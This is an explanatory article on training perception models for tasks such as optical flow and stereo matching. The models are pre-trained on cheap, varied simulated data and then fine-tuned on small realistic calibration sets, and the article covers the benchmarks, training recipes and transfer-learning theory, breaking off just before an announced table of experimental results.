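# Pre-training perception models on a cheap, varied simulator and fine-tuning them on a small realistic dataset

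## What the method is and what it is for

A perception model is a program that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as how far away each point in a photograph is, where the pedestrians are, or which way each part of a scene is moving. Nearly all current perception models are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on examples paired with the right answers, called labels. For each example, they compare the network's output with the label and shift the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Good models need hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled examples, and for some perception tasks nobody can label anywhere near that many real recordings.

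Pre-training on a cheap simulator and fine-tuning on a small realistic dataset is a way round this shortage. A simulator here is a program that computes what a sensor would record in an invented scene. In pre-training, developers train the model for a long time on data from a cheap simulator, which quickly makes labelled examples that are varied but not very realistic. In fine-tuning, they train the same model again, briefly, on a calibration set, a small set of labelled examples much closer to what the model will meet in use. In some projects the calibration set consists of real recordings. In others it comes from a realistic simulator, which is slower and more expensive to run but produces output close to what the real sensor would record. Developers hope that pre-training gives the model its general competence and that fine-tuning fits this competence to the real sensor, even in unseen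 scenarios, meaning kinds of scene that the calibration set does not contain.

### Why real labels are scarce

Labelling simulated images takes almost no effort because the program sets every object's position. *Reading the Table* (2026) describes a simple case in which a robot has to find the cards on a table during a game called Chef's Hat. The simulator arranges cards freely and projects their known three-dimensional positions into the camera image, which produces labelled pictures with no human work.

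Real recordings don't come with exact labels for distance or motion. Instruments such as laser scanners can measure distance, but there is no "optical flow camera" to measure motion, as one of the makers of a well-known test set complains in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Sintel at 10 years*. Marking motion by hand takes too long to do at scale. In *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) estimate that marking a few tens of points in a few seconds of video takes several annotator hours. They marked five points in each of 1,000 real image pairs, with 921,600 pixels per image. The marks were accurate, since other people who repeated some of them landed 0.58 pixels away on average, but five points per pair are enough to test a model and not to train one.

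Robot builders also use simulation because real data contains few rare cases and can be unsafe to collect. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), a description of a widely used robot simulator, lists both problems alongside the cost of annotation. A developer can simulate a near-collision as often as training requires.

Simulated images differ from real ones, so a model that does well in simulation usually loses accuracy on real data. This loss is the sim-to-real gap. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), a benchmark for rooms watched by many cameras, gives the typical explanation that models trained only on simulator images fit themselves to the simulator's particular lighting, materials and textures. Unrealistic images are only one cause, however. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a long monograph on robot learning, distinguishes an observation gap, where the simulator misrepresents what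 the sensor reports, from a distribution gap, where the training data leave out objects or layouts that appear in use. Fidelity, or how closely simulated data match the data the model will meet, affects the observation gap. Breadth, or the range of objects, layouts, motions, lighting and sensor settings a dataset covers, affects the distribution gap. A cheap simulator offers breadth but little fidelity, while a realistic one offers fidelity but is too expensive to provide much breadth. The two-stage method is meant to provide some of both.

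### Two tasks and two error measures

Much of the evidence comes from optical flow and stereo matching, two tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. Optical flow is the apparent horizontal and vertical motion of each pixel between one video frame and the next. Stereo matching compares two photographs taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. This shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects than for distant ones. The distance to a point is *fB/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *d* is the disparity. If *f* is 1,000 and *B* is half a metre, a disparity of 25 pixels means 20 metres and a disparity of 5 pixels means 100 metres. An error of one pixel changes the first estimate by less than a metre and the second by up to 25 metres. *WAFT-Stereo* (Wang and Deng,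 2026) describes stereo matching as a special case of optical flow in which the motion can only be horizontal, and many network designs serve both tasks with small changes.

Researchers score optical flow mainly by endpoint error, the distance in pixels between predicted and true motion, averaged over all pixels. If the true motion of a pixel is (*u*, *v*) and the prediction is (*û*, *v̂*), the error for that pixel is √((*û* − *u*)² + (*v̂* − *v*)²). For example, if the true motion is 10 pixels across and 0 down and the prediction is 13 across and 4 down, the error is 5 pixels.

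Stereo matching is usually scored by the pixel error rate, the percentage of pixels whose estimated disparity is off by more than a set number of pixels. The threshold varies between test sets, so their error rates are not directly comparable. A common variant comes from the driving benchmark KITTI, whose *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* counts a pixel as correct if its error is under 3 pixels or under 5 percent of the true value. An error of 4 pixels therefore counts as correct where the true disparity is 100 pixels but not where it is 20. KITTI calls the resulting error rate D1 for stereo and Fl for optical flow.

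Endpoint error and pixel error rate can give quite different impressions of the same model. In the figures that Reijalt and colleagues collected, RAFT, a flow network that later work treats as a reference point, has an average endpoint error of about 5 pixels on KITTI after training on synthetic data alone, yet it gets only about 17 percent of pixels wrong. A minority of very large errors must account for most of that average. Endpoint error grows with the size of each mistake, while the pixel error rate counts each pixel whose error exceeds a threshold once and ignores the rest.

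### The test sets

Sintel is an optical-flow test set that researchers made from an open-source animated fantasy film of the same name. They corrected how the rendering software computed motion, turned off transparency and reflections, and replaced the heroine's hair with simpler geometry. The set has 35 sequences, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *MPI Sintel Flow*. The researchers published the true motion for 23 of them and withheld it for the other 12, which are used for testing. The benchmark ranks methods by endpoint error.

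KITTI consists of real recordings from a car. KITTI's *Optical Flow Evaluation* lists 194 training scenes in the 2012 edition, all of a static world filmed from a moving camera, and 200 in the 2015 edition, which adds moving objects. Its labels come from a laser scanner, with three-dimensional car models fitted to the moving vehicles. Middlebury has static indoor scenes, for which Scharstein, Hirschmüller and colleagues (2014), in *High-Resolution Stereo Datasets with Subpixel-Accurate Ground Truth*, projected patterns of light onto the objects to measure disparity to within 0.2 pixels. Such careful measurement limits the dataset's size to 15 training pairs and 15 test pairs. Middlebury ranks methods by the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 2 pixels. ETH3D mixes indoor and outdoor scenes and uses stricter thresholds of 1 pixel or half a pixel. Booster concentrates on shiny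 and transparent objects, which many depth sensors and models fail on.

These realistic datasets are all tiny compared with the synthetic ones used for pre-training. Wang and Deng estimate that all the public real stereo data together are a thousand times smaller than the synthetic data. Mayer (2016) lists 1,064 training frames for Sintel and about 200 for each edition of KITTI, against 21,818 for FlyingThings3D, a cheap synthetic dataset of everyday objects flying about at random. FlyingThings3D and the even simpler FlyingChairs, in which rendered chairs slide across photographs, remain the standard pre-training data for optical flow. Models are usually trained on FlyingChairs first because that order gives better results.

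Researchers often use the part of a benchmark such as Sintel or KITTI that has published labels as the calibration set, and the withheld part as the test set. A calibration set from Sintel comes from a realistic, though stylised, simulator, while one from KITTI is real data.

There is some doubt about how far these benchmarks can be trusted. Sintel's makers hold that accuracy on their film predicts accuracy on real video, and Reijalt and colleagues found this broadly true when they ran a large range of flow models on 8,204 real frame pairs. But among the models that beat RAFT on Sintel, KITTI and Spring, a newer film-derived benchmark, lower benchmark error did not improve accuracy on the real pairs and sometimes came with worse accuracy. All of these models had trained only on the flying chairs and objects, so the finding concerns zero-shot accuracy rather than fine-tuning. It is still a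 reason to discount small improvements on a single benchmark.

### The recipe

Wang and Deng, for example, trained a stereo network on synthetic data and then fine-tuned it on real driving scenes from KITTI.

The method starts with a large amount of inexpensive data. A developer with their own simulator would write a program that picks objects, layouts, lights and camera settings at random and renders each scene with its label. Wang and Deng instead pooled twelve existing synthetic datasets, about 7.7 million image pairs. The small version of their network got 71 percent of ETH3D's pixels wrong when trained on 35,000 pairs from a single synthetic source, against under 1 percent when trained on the full pool. The same restriction raised a rival design's error only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, so the effect of narrow data depends heavily on the network. Some of the pool was less crude, including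 film renderings and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-made imitation of KITTI's own streets.

Wang and Deng then pre-trained for 400,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once on a batch of 32 examples. They used a learning rate of 0.0005, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The run used 12.8 million examples, so the average synthetic pair appeared fewer than two times.

The developer then assembles the calibration set, here the 394 training scenes from the two editions of KITTI, or one real scene for roughly every 20,000 synthetic pairs. The developer must keep some realistic data out of this set because, as *Physical AI* points out for robot trials, evidence used to fit a system cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

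Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues with the calibration set in place of the simulator data. Wang and Deng used a learning rate of 0.0001, a fifth of the pre-training rate, for 3,000 steps of 16 examples. That makes 48,000 examples, under half a percent of the pre-training total, but each KITTI scene came up about 120 times. The learning rate is kept low because, with large updates and so much repetition, a network can fit the quirks of a few hundred pictures and lose abilities it gained in pre-training, which is known as forgetting.

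The developer also has to decide which weights to train during fine-tuning. Training all of them lets the network adapt most to the realistic data, but it also lets the network forget the most from pre-training. The alternative is to freeze some layers, usually the early ones that detect edges and textures, and train the rest. Low-rank adaptation is a compromise that keeps a large weight matrix *W* fixed and trains a small correction to it, the product *BA* of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,384 trainable numbers, compared with about a million in the full matrix. Wang and Deng used rank 8 for the part of their network that extracts image features, an existing network called Depth Anything V2, and kept its original weights frozen. They allowed the weights in the remaining parts to change.

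The last step is testing, which should cover both scenes like those in the calibration set and scenes unlike them. A very short fine-tuning stage cut Wang and Deng's error rate on KITTI's withheld 2015 scenes from 2.88 percent to 1.28 percent. Those scenes show more driving in the same style, so the result doesn't show how the KITTI-tuned network would perform indoors, and Wang and Deng mention that others have found a strong dataset bias in KITTI. For Middlebury they fine-tuned the pre-trained model separately on different data, and for ETH3D they submitted it without fine-tuning, so the three leaderboard results come from three different sets of weights. Other experiments have found that fine-tuning can considerably reduce accuracy on scenes unlike those in the fine-tuning set.

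A fair test also compares the fine-tuned model with two baselines, the pre-trained model without fine-tuning and a model trained only on the calibration set. Only the second comparison shows whether the simulated data helped. If the fine-tuned model does worse than the model trained only on the calibration set, the result is called negative transfer. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) applies the term when both models get the same amount of target data.

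### What it saves

These numbers are invented to show the proportions. Suppose the fast simulator takes 0.1 seconds per image and the realistic one takes 10 minutes, each on a single machine. A million images from the fast simulator would take about 28 hours. A thousand from the realistic one would take about a week, and a million would take about 19 years.

The whole method takes about eight days of computing, most of it spent on the small realistic set used for calibration. One realistic image takes as much computing as 6,000 pre-training images, so the thousand realistic images take six times as long as the million pre-training ones. Doubling the pre-training data would add a day and doubling the calibration set would add a week, which is why the size and choice of the calibration set deserve so much attention. Extra machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computing time.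 If the calibration set comes from real sensors, the cost lies in people, vehicles and measuring equipment, and may not grow in proportion to the number of images.

Real figures for cheap simulation are of a similar order. *Physical AI* cites a robotics project that produced 780,000 simulated robot movements in 11 hours, about twenty a second, presumably on many machines at once. Human demonstrators would have needed about 6,500 hours. The project recorded actions rather than labelled images, but the economics are similar.

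### Three meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has several meanings, and papers do not always specify which one applies. Here it means fine-tuning the perception model's weights on the calibration set.

Engineers also calibrate simulators by adjusting their settings until the output matches real-world measurements. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) give an example from radio in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*. An operator places a few test transmitters and receivers in a real street and records the signals *H*. The simulator predicts signals *Ĥ*(*ρ*) from guesses *ρ* for how the walls reflect and absorb radio waves, and the engineers search for the *ρ* that brings the prediction closest to the measurement. This procedure does not use the perception model. Adjusting *ρ* cannot correct for a simulated wall in the wrong place, although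 Ruah and colleagues describe a method that estimates the resulting signal errors separately. The two kinds of calibration combine well because a calibrated simulator is a natural source for a realistic calibration set.

The remaining meaning of "calibration" concerns a model's confidence. Many models attach a probability to each answer, such as 80 percent that a shape is a cyclist. Statisticians call a model calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. This is separate from accuracy, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Fine-tuning may improve or worsen this kind of calibration, but improving it is not the purpose.

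### Alternatives

The simplest alternative is to stop after pre-training and use the model zero-shot, meaning on a dataset from which it has had no training examples. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) gives the usual rule for stereo matching, which allows any training data except data from the four test sets, KITTI 2012, KITTI 2015, ETH3D and Middlebury. A zero-shot model may therefore still depend on real data. Wang and Deng's synthetic-only network, for example, includes a Depth Anything V2 component that was trained partly on real photographs. *Physical AI* notes that real recordings may already have been used to set the simulator's parameters or to choose the best version of a model.

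Domain randomisation tries to make zero-shot use work by varying the simulator's settings so widely and randomly that reality looks like one more variation. In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, a detector trained only on images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to about 1.5 centimetres, as He and Xu recount. Wide ranges are not enough on their own, because a range may include the real conditions and still produce almost no examples near them, according to *Physical AI*. Randomisation can also be used within the two-stage recipe, to make the simulated pre-training data more varied.

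Joint training, also called co-training, uses the simulated and realistic data together from the start. The network minimises a weighted sum of its errors on the two sources, with weights chosen so that the simulated data do not outweigh the few realistic examples. Because the simulated data stay in training throughout, the network should forget less of what it learned from them. Joint training and fine-tuning can also be combined. For Middlebury, Wang and Deng started from their pre-trained model and trained it for another 50,000 steps on a mix of real and synthetic pairs.

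Adaptation to unlabelled real data uses raw recordings, which are plentiful even where labels are not. One approach, which *Reading the Table* outlines, uses real reference images to train a separate model that makes simulated images look realistic while keeping their labels valid. In another, a strong existing model, called the teacher, labels the real recordings, and a new model is trained on those labels. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) describes 1.4 million real stereo pairs labelled this way, after an automatic consistency check removed doubtful ones, and *Lite Any Stereo* (2025) describes a similar collection of half a million. The teacher's labels cover nearly every pixel, whereas a laser scanner leaves most of them blank, and *Lite Any Stereo* prefers the teacher's labels for that reason even where measured labels exist. However, the new model also learns any mistakes the teacher makes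 consistently enough to pass the check.

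## What theory predicts

The theory behind two-stage training comes from statistics and applies to any pair of datasets. The source is the pre-training data, here the varied simulator's output, and the target is data of the kind in the calibration set. The mathematics is the same whether the target data come from a realistic simulator or real sensors. Most of the theorems concern models far simpler than a perception network, often a weighted sum of the inputs. They help explain why fine-tuning works or fails, but they cannot predict a stereo network's error rate.

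### Bounds based on how far two datasets differ

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a model trained only on source data can do on target data. They considered models that answer yes or no, and proved that every such model *h* satisfies

target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + *d*/2 + *λ*,

apart from a correction that shrinks as the samples grow. The quantity *d* measures how far the inputs differ. Take any two models of the kind under study, and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is *d*/2. The last term, *λ*, covers disagreement between the labels. It is the source error plus the target error of the single model that does best on both together, so it is large when the two datasets call for different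 answers to the same input.

For the proof, let *h*\* be that best joint model. Wherever *h* is wrong on the target, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two models disagree. They disagree on the target at most *d*/2 more often than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these terms gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated distance. Ben-David and colleagues trained models on Amazon reviews of one kind of product, tested them on reviews of another, and found that the loss in accuracy tracked this estimate.

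The bound is very loose for simulated data, though. A network can usually distinguish a rendered image from a photograph, so the estimated *d* comes close to its maximum of 2, and the bound then allows a target error of 100 percent. Even for the reviews, the distance term alone was sometimes well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) use a small example to show where the looseness comes from. The input is a single number, and the model has to learn that the right answer is "yes" above a threshold of 0.5. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and target inputs between 0 and 1. A model with its threshold at 0.6 gets 5 percent of source inputs and 10 percent of target inputs wrong, and every other incorrect threshold between 0 and 1 also has exactly twice the error rate on the target. The target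 error therefore approaches zero with enough source data. Yet even a milder version of *d*/2, which compares each model only with the correct one, is a quarter no matter how much source data there is, because it reflects the worst model in the class, which training would discard early on.

The bound also does not describe fine-tuning. Ben-David and colleagues extended it to a model that minimises a weighted sum of source and target errors. According to their formula, it is best to ignore the source once there are enough target examples, about 3,130 in an illustration with a model of some 1,600 weights. But this choice minimises an upper limit on the error, which may be far above the error itself, and the formula does not depend on the weights from which training starts.

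### One set of right weights and two mixes of inputs

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, avoided the distance term by following the training procedure step by step. Their model is linear regression. It multiplies each number in the input *x* by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the prediction *w*·*x*. The correct value is *w*\*·*x* plus random noise of variance *σ*². Training starts from weights of zero and goes through *M* source examples and then *N* target examples, using each once. After each example, stochastic gradient descent updates the weights by the rule

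*w* ← *w* − *γ* (*w*·*x* − *y*) *x*,

where *y* is the label and *γ* the learning rate. The change is proportional to the current mistake, and a weight moves only if its own input was active in that example. Each stage has its own initial learning rate, which then halves at regular intervals.

The source and the target differ in their mix of inputs, but the same weights *w*\* are best for both. In the simplest version, the inputs are uncorrelated, and input *i* has an average squared size of *μᵢ* in the source and *λᵢ* in the target. The excess risk, the target error beyond the unavoidable error from noise, is half the sum of *λᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *w*\**ᵢ*)². An error in a weight therefore increases the excess risk in proportion to its input's average squared size in the target.

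Wu and colleagues split the excess risk into two parts. The bias is what remains of the error in the starting weights. If the learning rates were constant, at *γ*₀ for pre-training and *γ*₁ for fine-tuning, its main part would be proportional to

Σ*ᵢ* *λᵢ* (1 − *γ*₀*μᵢ*)²ᴹ (1 − *γ*₁*λᵢ*)²ᴺ (*w*\**ᵢ*)².

Each source example shrinks the error in weight *i* by a factor that depends on *μᵢ*, and each target example shrinks it by a factor that depends on *λᵢ*. Suppose an input varies a lot in the target (*λ* = 1) and hardly at all in the simulator (*μ* = 0.001), with both learning rates at 0.1. A thousand simulated examples leave 90 percent of the error in that weight, and 30 target examples then cut it to about 4 percent. Training on the simulator alone would take about 32,000 examples to get that far. If the two values are swapped, the simulated examples remove nearly all the error and the target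 examples add almost nothing. The two stages can therefore complement each other by reducing the error in different weights.

The variance is the error caused by noise in the labels. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order *σ*²(*D*₁/*M* + *D*₂/*N*). Here *D*₂ is roughly the number of weights that fine-tuning moves appreciably. *D*₁ is a similar count for pre-training. It gives more weight to inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, and less to anything that fine-tuning overwrites. When *N* is small and the learning rate is high, *D*₂/*N* is large because the model fits the noise in the few labels it has. A lower rate reduces *D*₂. This is a statistical reason for the low fine-tuning rate in recipes such as Wang and Deng's, in addition to the usual one of limiting forgetting.

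Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound to within a constant factor, provided the signal is not much stronger than the noise. The matching bounds make it possible to compare training strategies, which was not possible with the older bound.

For a large class of problems, pre-training on the order of *N*² source examples, with no fine-tuning, does as well as training only on *N* target examples. KITTI's 394 labelled training scenes would then correspond to about 155,000 simulated ones, and Wang and Deng's 7.7 million synthetic pairs to about 2,800 real ones. These figures are only illustrative, since the theorem leaves out constants and a stereo network is not a linear regression. The inputs that matter most in the target must also vary strongly in the source, and the source data needed grows with the largest ratio *λᵢ*/*μᵢ* among them. If the simulator varies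 one important input a thousand times less than the target does, the amount needed can grow a thousandfold. In this theory, a varied simulator helps because it keeps these ratios small.

Fine-tuning relaxes the condition because even a few target examples are enough to learn the inputs that vary most in the target, so the simulator no longer has to cover them. It still has to cover inputs that vary moderately, which affect the result but vary too little to be learned from a few target examples. With more target examples, fewer inputs fall in this group and less simulated data is required.

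In some cases the saving is polynomial, meaning that the amount of data needed grows as a lower power of the accuracy required. Wu and colleagues constructed a case in which only two inputs affect the answer. The first varies strongly in the target and almost never in the source. The second varies strongly in the source but weakly in the target, where it is hidden among many equally weak inputs that have no effect. Bringing the excess risk below a small number *ε* takes at least on the order of *ε*^(−1.5) samples with target data alone, or *ε*^(−2) with source data alone. With both stages, about 1/*ε* samples of each are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Pre-training learns the weight on the second input, and fine-tuning at a very low learning rate learns the weight on the first while barely changing the weights on the weak inputs. The logarithmic factors are large enough that, with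 every constant set to one, the two-stage method needs fewer samples in total than target data alone only once *ε* is down to about 0.0001.

In simulations with 200 inputs, Wu and colleagues found that the benefit can disappear quickly. They pre-trained on 5,000 source examples and reversed the order of the strongest inputs in the source, so that, among these, the inputs that varied most in the target varied least in the source. With 5 inputs reversed, pre-training alone matched training on target data. With 10, it fell well short, but a small amount of fine-tuning closed the gap. With 20, fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training from scratch.

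Two features of the theorem limit how far it applies to perception. It assumes one pass through the data, which is close to how Wang and Deng pre-trained but far from how they fine-tuned. It also measures error on the same mix of inputs that the calibration set is drawn from, so it gives no guarantee about unseen scenarios.

### What a target example is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the relation between two datasets by a number they call the transfer exponent, *ρ*. It is the smallest number for which every model satisfies

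target error ≤ (*C* × source error)^(1/*ρ*),

where *C* is a constant and both errors count only what exceeds the best achievable. With *C* = 1 and *ρ* = 1, a model that is 1 percent worse than the best on the source is at most 1 percent worse on the target. With *ρ* = 2 it may be 10 percent worse. If the labels are equally noisy in both datasets, *n* source examples are worth about *n*^(1/*ρ*) target examples, so an exponent of 2 gives the same square-root exchange as Wu and colleagues' theorem.

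The exponent *ρ* can be combined with the computing each image takes to estimate when cheap images are the better choice. Suppose, as in the previous section's invented example, that one realistic image takes as much computing as 6,000 cheap ones. If *ρ* is 2 and the constants are 1, a million cheap images are worth a thousand realistic ones and take a sixth of the computing. The advantage disappears at 6,000 realistic images, and beyond that rendering realistic images takes less computing than matching them with cheap ones. A developer will not know *ρ*, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that doesn't need it. It repeatedly doubles the spending on both kinds of data until either is enough, at a total cost close to that of the cheaper option. They describe it as theoretical, and it also requires a large set of unlabelled target inputs.

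The exponent *ρ* can differ in the two directions, so data from A may prepare a model well for B even when data from B prepares it poorly for A. The exponent depends on how many source examples fall near the boundary where the right answer changes. If the simulator rarely produces such examples, *ρ* is large. If it produces more of them than reality does, *ρ* can fall below 1, and a simulated example is then more useful than a real one. In principle, a simulator that over-represents near-collisions could have this advantage for a model that must detect them.

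They also showed that, up to constant factors, the best possible guarantee is the one a developer would get by using only the more informative dataset. This guarantee must hold for the hardest problem with a given transfer exponent. It is therefore consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues, who analysed each problem separately and found some in which combining the datasets does far better than using either alone. A developer cannot conclude from the transfer exponent alone that two-stage training will bring such a gain.

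### When the simulator's answers are wrong

Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the simulator's labels are right and only the mix of inputs differs. Simulated labels are exact for the simulated scene, but the theorem also requires the same image to have the same correct label in the simulator and in use.

When a model judges distance from a single photograph, the right answer depends on the camera. A car 1.8 metres wide that spans 60 pixels is 30 metres away if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and 60 metres away if it is 2,000. A simulator with the wrong focal length would therefore lead to weights that are wrong for the real camera, even though every label is correct for the simulated one. Stereo matching comes closer to satisfying the premise, because the shift between two images is a property of the images themselves. There are still exceptions, such as windows, where one dataset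 may label the glass and another the scene behind it. The premise can also fail with perfect labels if the model is too simple to fit everything, because the weights that fit best then depend on which inputs are common.

Wu and colleagues left wrong labels as an open problem. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies the case where both datasets have the same inputs but the synthetic labels follow the weights *w*\* + *δ* instead of *w*\*. After long pre-training, the model's weights are close to *w*\* + *δ*, and fine-tuning has to remove *δ* just as it would remove the error of a random start. With enough real data, fine-tuning removes *δ* completely, whereas mixing the two datasets throughout training leaves a permanent error. With little real data, the part of *δ* that affects weakly varying inputs remains.

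Li and Zou also derived an exact condition for pre-training to help. With a single weight, whose true value is *θ* and whose starting value is *w*₀, pre-training on *M* synthetic examples with label noise of variance *σ*² lowers the final error if and only if

*δ*² + *σ*²/*M* < (*w*₀ − *θ*)².

Suppose the true weight is 1 and training starts from 0. A simulator whose data imply a weight of 0.8 has *δ*² = 0.04 and helps after only a few examples. One whose data imply 2.1 has *δ*² = 1.21 and never helps, however much of its data the developer uses. If training instead starts from an existing model with a weight of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.01, and the first simulator makes the model worse. A developer who starts with a strong network trained on photographs therefore needs a better simulator than one who starts with random weights.

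The gain or loss from pre-training fades as fine-tuning goes on. After ten real examples at a learning rate of 0.1, 12 percent of it remains. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and a fixed amount of real data, Li and Zou found that more synthetic data kept helping when the simulator's errors were mild, but eventually raised the model's error when they were not. Small image and language experiments showed the same general contrast between staged and mixed training, though their synthetic data came from a pre-trained model instead of a simulator. A cheap simulator usually has both the wrong mix of inputs and some wrong answers, and neither theorem covers that combination.

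### A worked example with two weights

In a model with two weights, fine-tuning can fit the calibration set perfectly and still do harm. The true relation is *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the right weights are (1, 1), but pre-training on the simulator has given (0.8, 1.0). The first weight may be too low because *x*₁ varied too little in the simulator, which more simulated data would correct, or because the simulator's physics gives *x*₁ too weak an effect, which more simulated data would not correct. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights in either case.

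Suppose that *x*₁ = *x*₂ in every calibration scene. When both are 1, the model with starting weights (0.8, 1.0) predicts 1.8, but the answer is 2. The update rule moves each weight in proportion to its own input, so both weights rise by the same amount until the error is gone, at (0.9, 1.1). Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the general rule that gradient descent run to convergence ends at the weights closest to the starting ones among all those that fit the new data. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these scenes, and (0.9, 1.1) is the closest such pair to (0.8, 1.0).

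The table gives the size of the error on four kinds of scene.

| Weights | *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 | *x*₁ = 1 alone | *x*₂ = 1 alone | *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained: (0.8, 1.0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned halfway on *x*₁ = *x*₂: (0.85, 1.05) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned fully on *x*₁ = *x*₂: (0.9, 1.1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned on one scene with *x*₁ alone: (1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

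Full fine-tuning halves the error on scenes with *x*₁ alone but creates an error on scenes with *x*₂ alone, which the pre-trained model got right. Adding a thousand more scenes with *x*₁ = *x*₂ would not change either error, and the model would make no errors when tested on such scenes. The model is also perfect by Wu and colleagues' measure, because the difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂ never varies in the target. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate reduces the new error but leaves more of the old one.

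Whether the model has improved on scenes with only one active input depends on the error measure. If the two kinds of scene are equally common, the average error is 0.1 both before and after fine-tuning, but the average squared error falls from 0.02 to 0.01. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as one set of weights fits all the data, fitting a new dataset never moves the model further from those weights. Here the distance falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. They also show that accuracy on earlier data can still get worse. Their motivating example is a pedestrian detector that is trained in one country after another and may stop working in the earlier ones.

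A single calibration scene with *x*₁ alone does better than any number with *x*₁ = *x*₂, because it changes only the first weight and moves it to exactly the right value. A scene with *x*₂ alone would have changed nothing, since the model already gets it right. The most useful scene is the one that isolates the simulator's error, but a developer does not usually know in advance which scene that is. One scene is enough only because the label has no noise. If the label were too high by 0.1, the first weight would end at 1.1.

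### From linear models to networks

Neural networks learn both which features to extract from the input and how to weight them, and fine-tuning can distort good pre-trained features. Theory for this case is more recent and still depends on simplified networks. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) includes an analysis of deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear steps. It finds that pre-training on plentiful data always beats starting from random weights if the two tasks are related. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) covers a small non-linear network whose weights are fine-tuned at different speeds. In its experiments, this method learned a new feature with little damage to the old ones, as did penalizing large changes to the pre-trained weights.

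The model that performs best on simulated data may not be the best one to fine-tune. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) proves that in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the penalty that minimises source error almost never minimises target error after transfer. Developers who choose pre-training settings by accuracy on simulated test images may therefore choose the wrong ones. Accuracy on realistic data after fine-tuning is a safer test.

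*A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021) takes a more empirical approach, with vision networks pre-trained on synthetic images and fine-tuned on real ones. It finds that the error after fine-tuning follows

test error ≈ *D n*^(−*α*) + *C*,

where *n* is the number of synthetic images, *D* and *α* describe how fast pre-training helps, and *C* is a "transfer gap" that more synthetic images cannot remove. If *C* is 10 percent, *α* is 0.5 and the current error is 18 percent, four times as many synthetic images would bring the error to 14 percent, and no number of them would bring it below 10. Developers can estimate these constants from a few pre-training runs of different sizes, and so judge whether to produce more cheap data or to spend the effort on better simulated images or a better calibration set.

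## Optical-flow experiments on the order of training data

In theory, the result of fine-tuning depends on the pre-trained weights, so training on the same two datasets in a different order can produce a different model. Researchers first tested this under controlled conditions on optical flow, in 2016 and 2018. Most of their networks had endpoint errors of around 4 pixels on Sintel, while the best recent networks get close to 1 pixel after training on the same two datasets. The experiments still matter because most optical-flow networks since then have been trained in the order that performed best.

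Sintel comes in a clean version and a final version, which adds effects such as motion blur. The figures below are for the clean version unless marked otherwise.

### Two cheap datasets

FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, usually shortened to Chairs and Things, both come from cheap simulators. For each Chairs example, a program pastes pictures of chairs onto a photograph of a city or landscape, then shifts, rotates and scales the background and each chair by small random amounts to produce the second image. The program computes the exact flow at each pixel, even where a chair hides the background in the second image. Each chair also moves along with the background, which imitates a moving camera. All motion is within the image plane. Chairs has about 22,000 image pairs.

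Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, give two reasons for choosing chairs. Chairs have fine structure and irregular outlines, and flying chairs look nothing like ordinary scenes. If a network trained on them works on real video, it must have learned to match points between images, not just what typical scenes look like.

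Things has about 22,000 rendered images. Objects from a library of 3D models fly along straight paths in front of simple geometric shapes as the camera moves. The objects rotate in 3D, show lighting effects and come in many more kinds than chairs. Things is more realistic and varied than Chairs, so one would expect it to be the better training set.

### The order experiment

Ilg, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *FlowNet 2.0*, found the opposite. They trained FlowNetS, a network that receives the two images stacked together and has no built-in way to compare them. Every network in the comparison trained on the same schedule, with 1.2 million steps followed by fine-tuning at lower learning rates, and only the data differed. The tests were zero-shot, since no network trained on Sintel or KITTI.

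Mayer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slimmer version of FlowNetC, a network with a layer that directly compares patches of the two images. They also tested the reverse order. The table gives endpoint errors in pixels.

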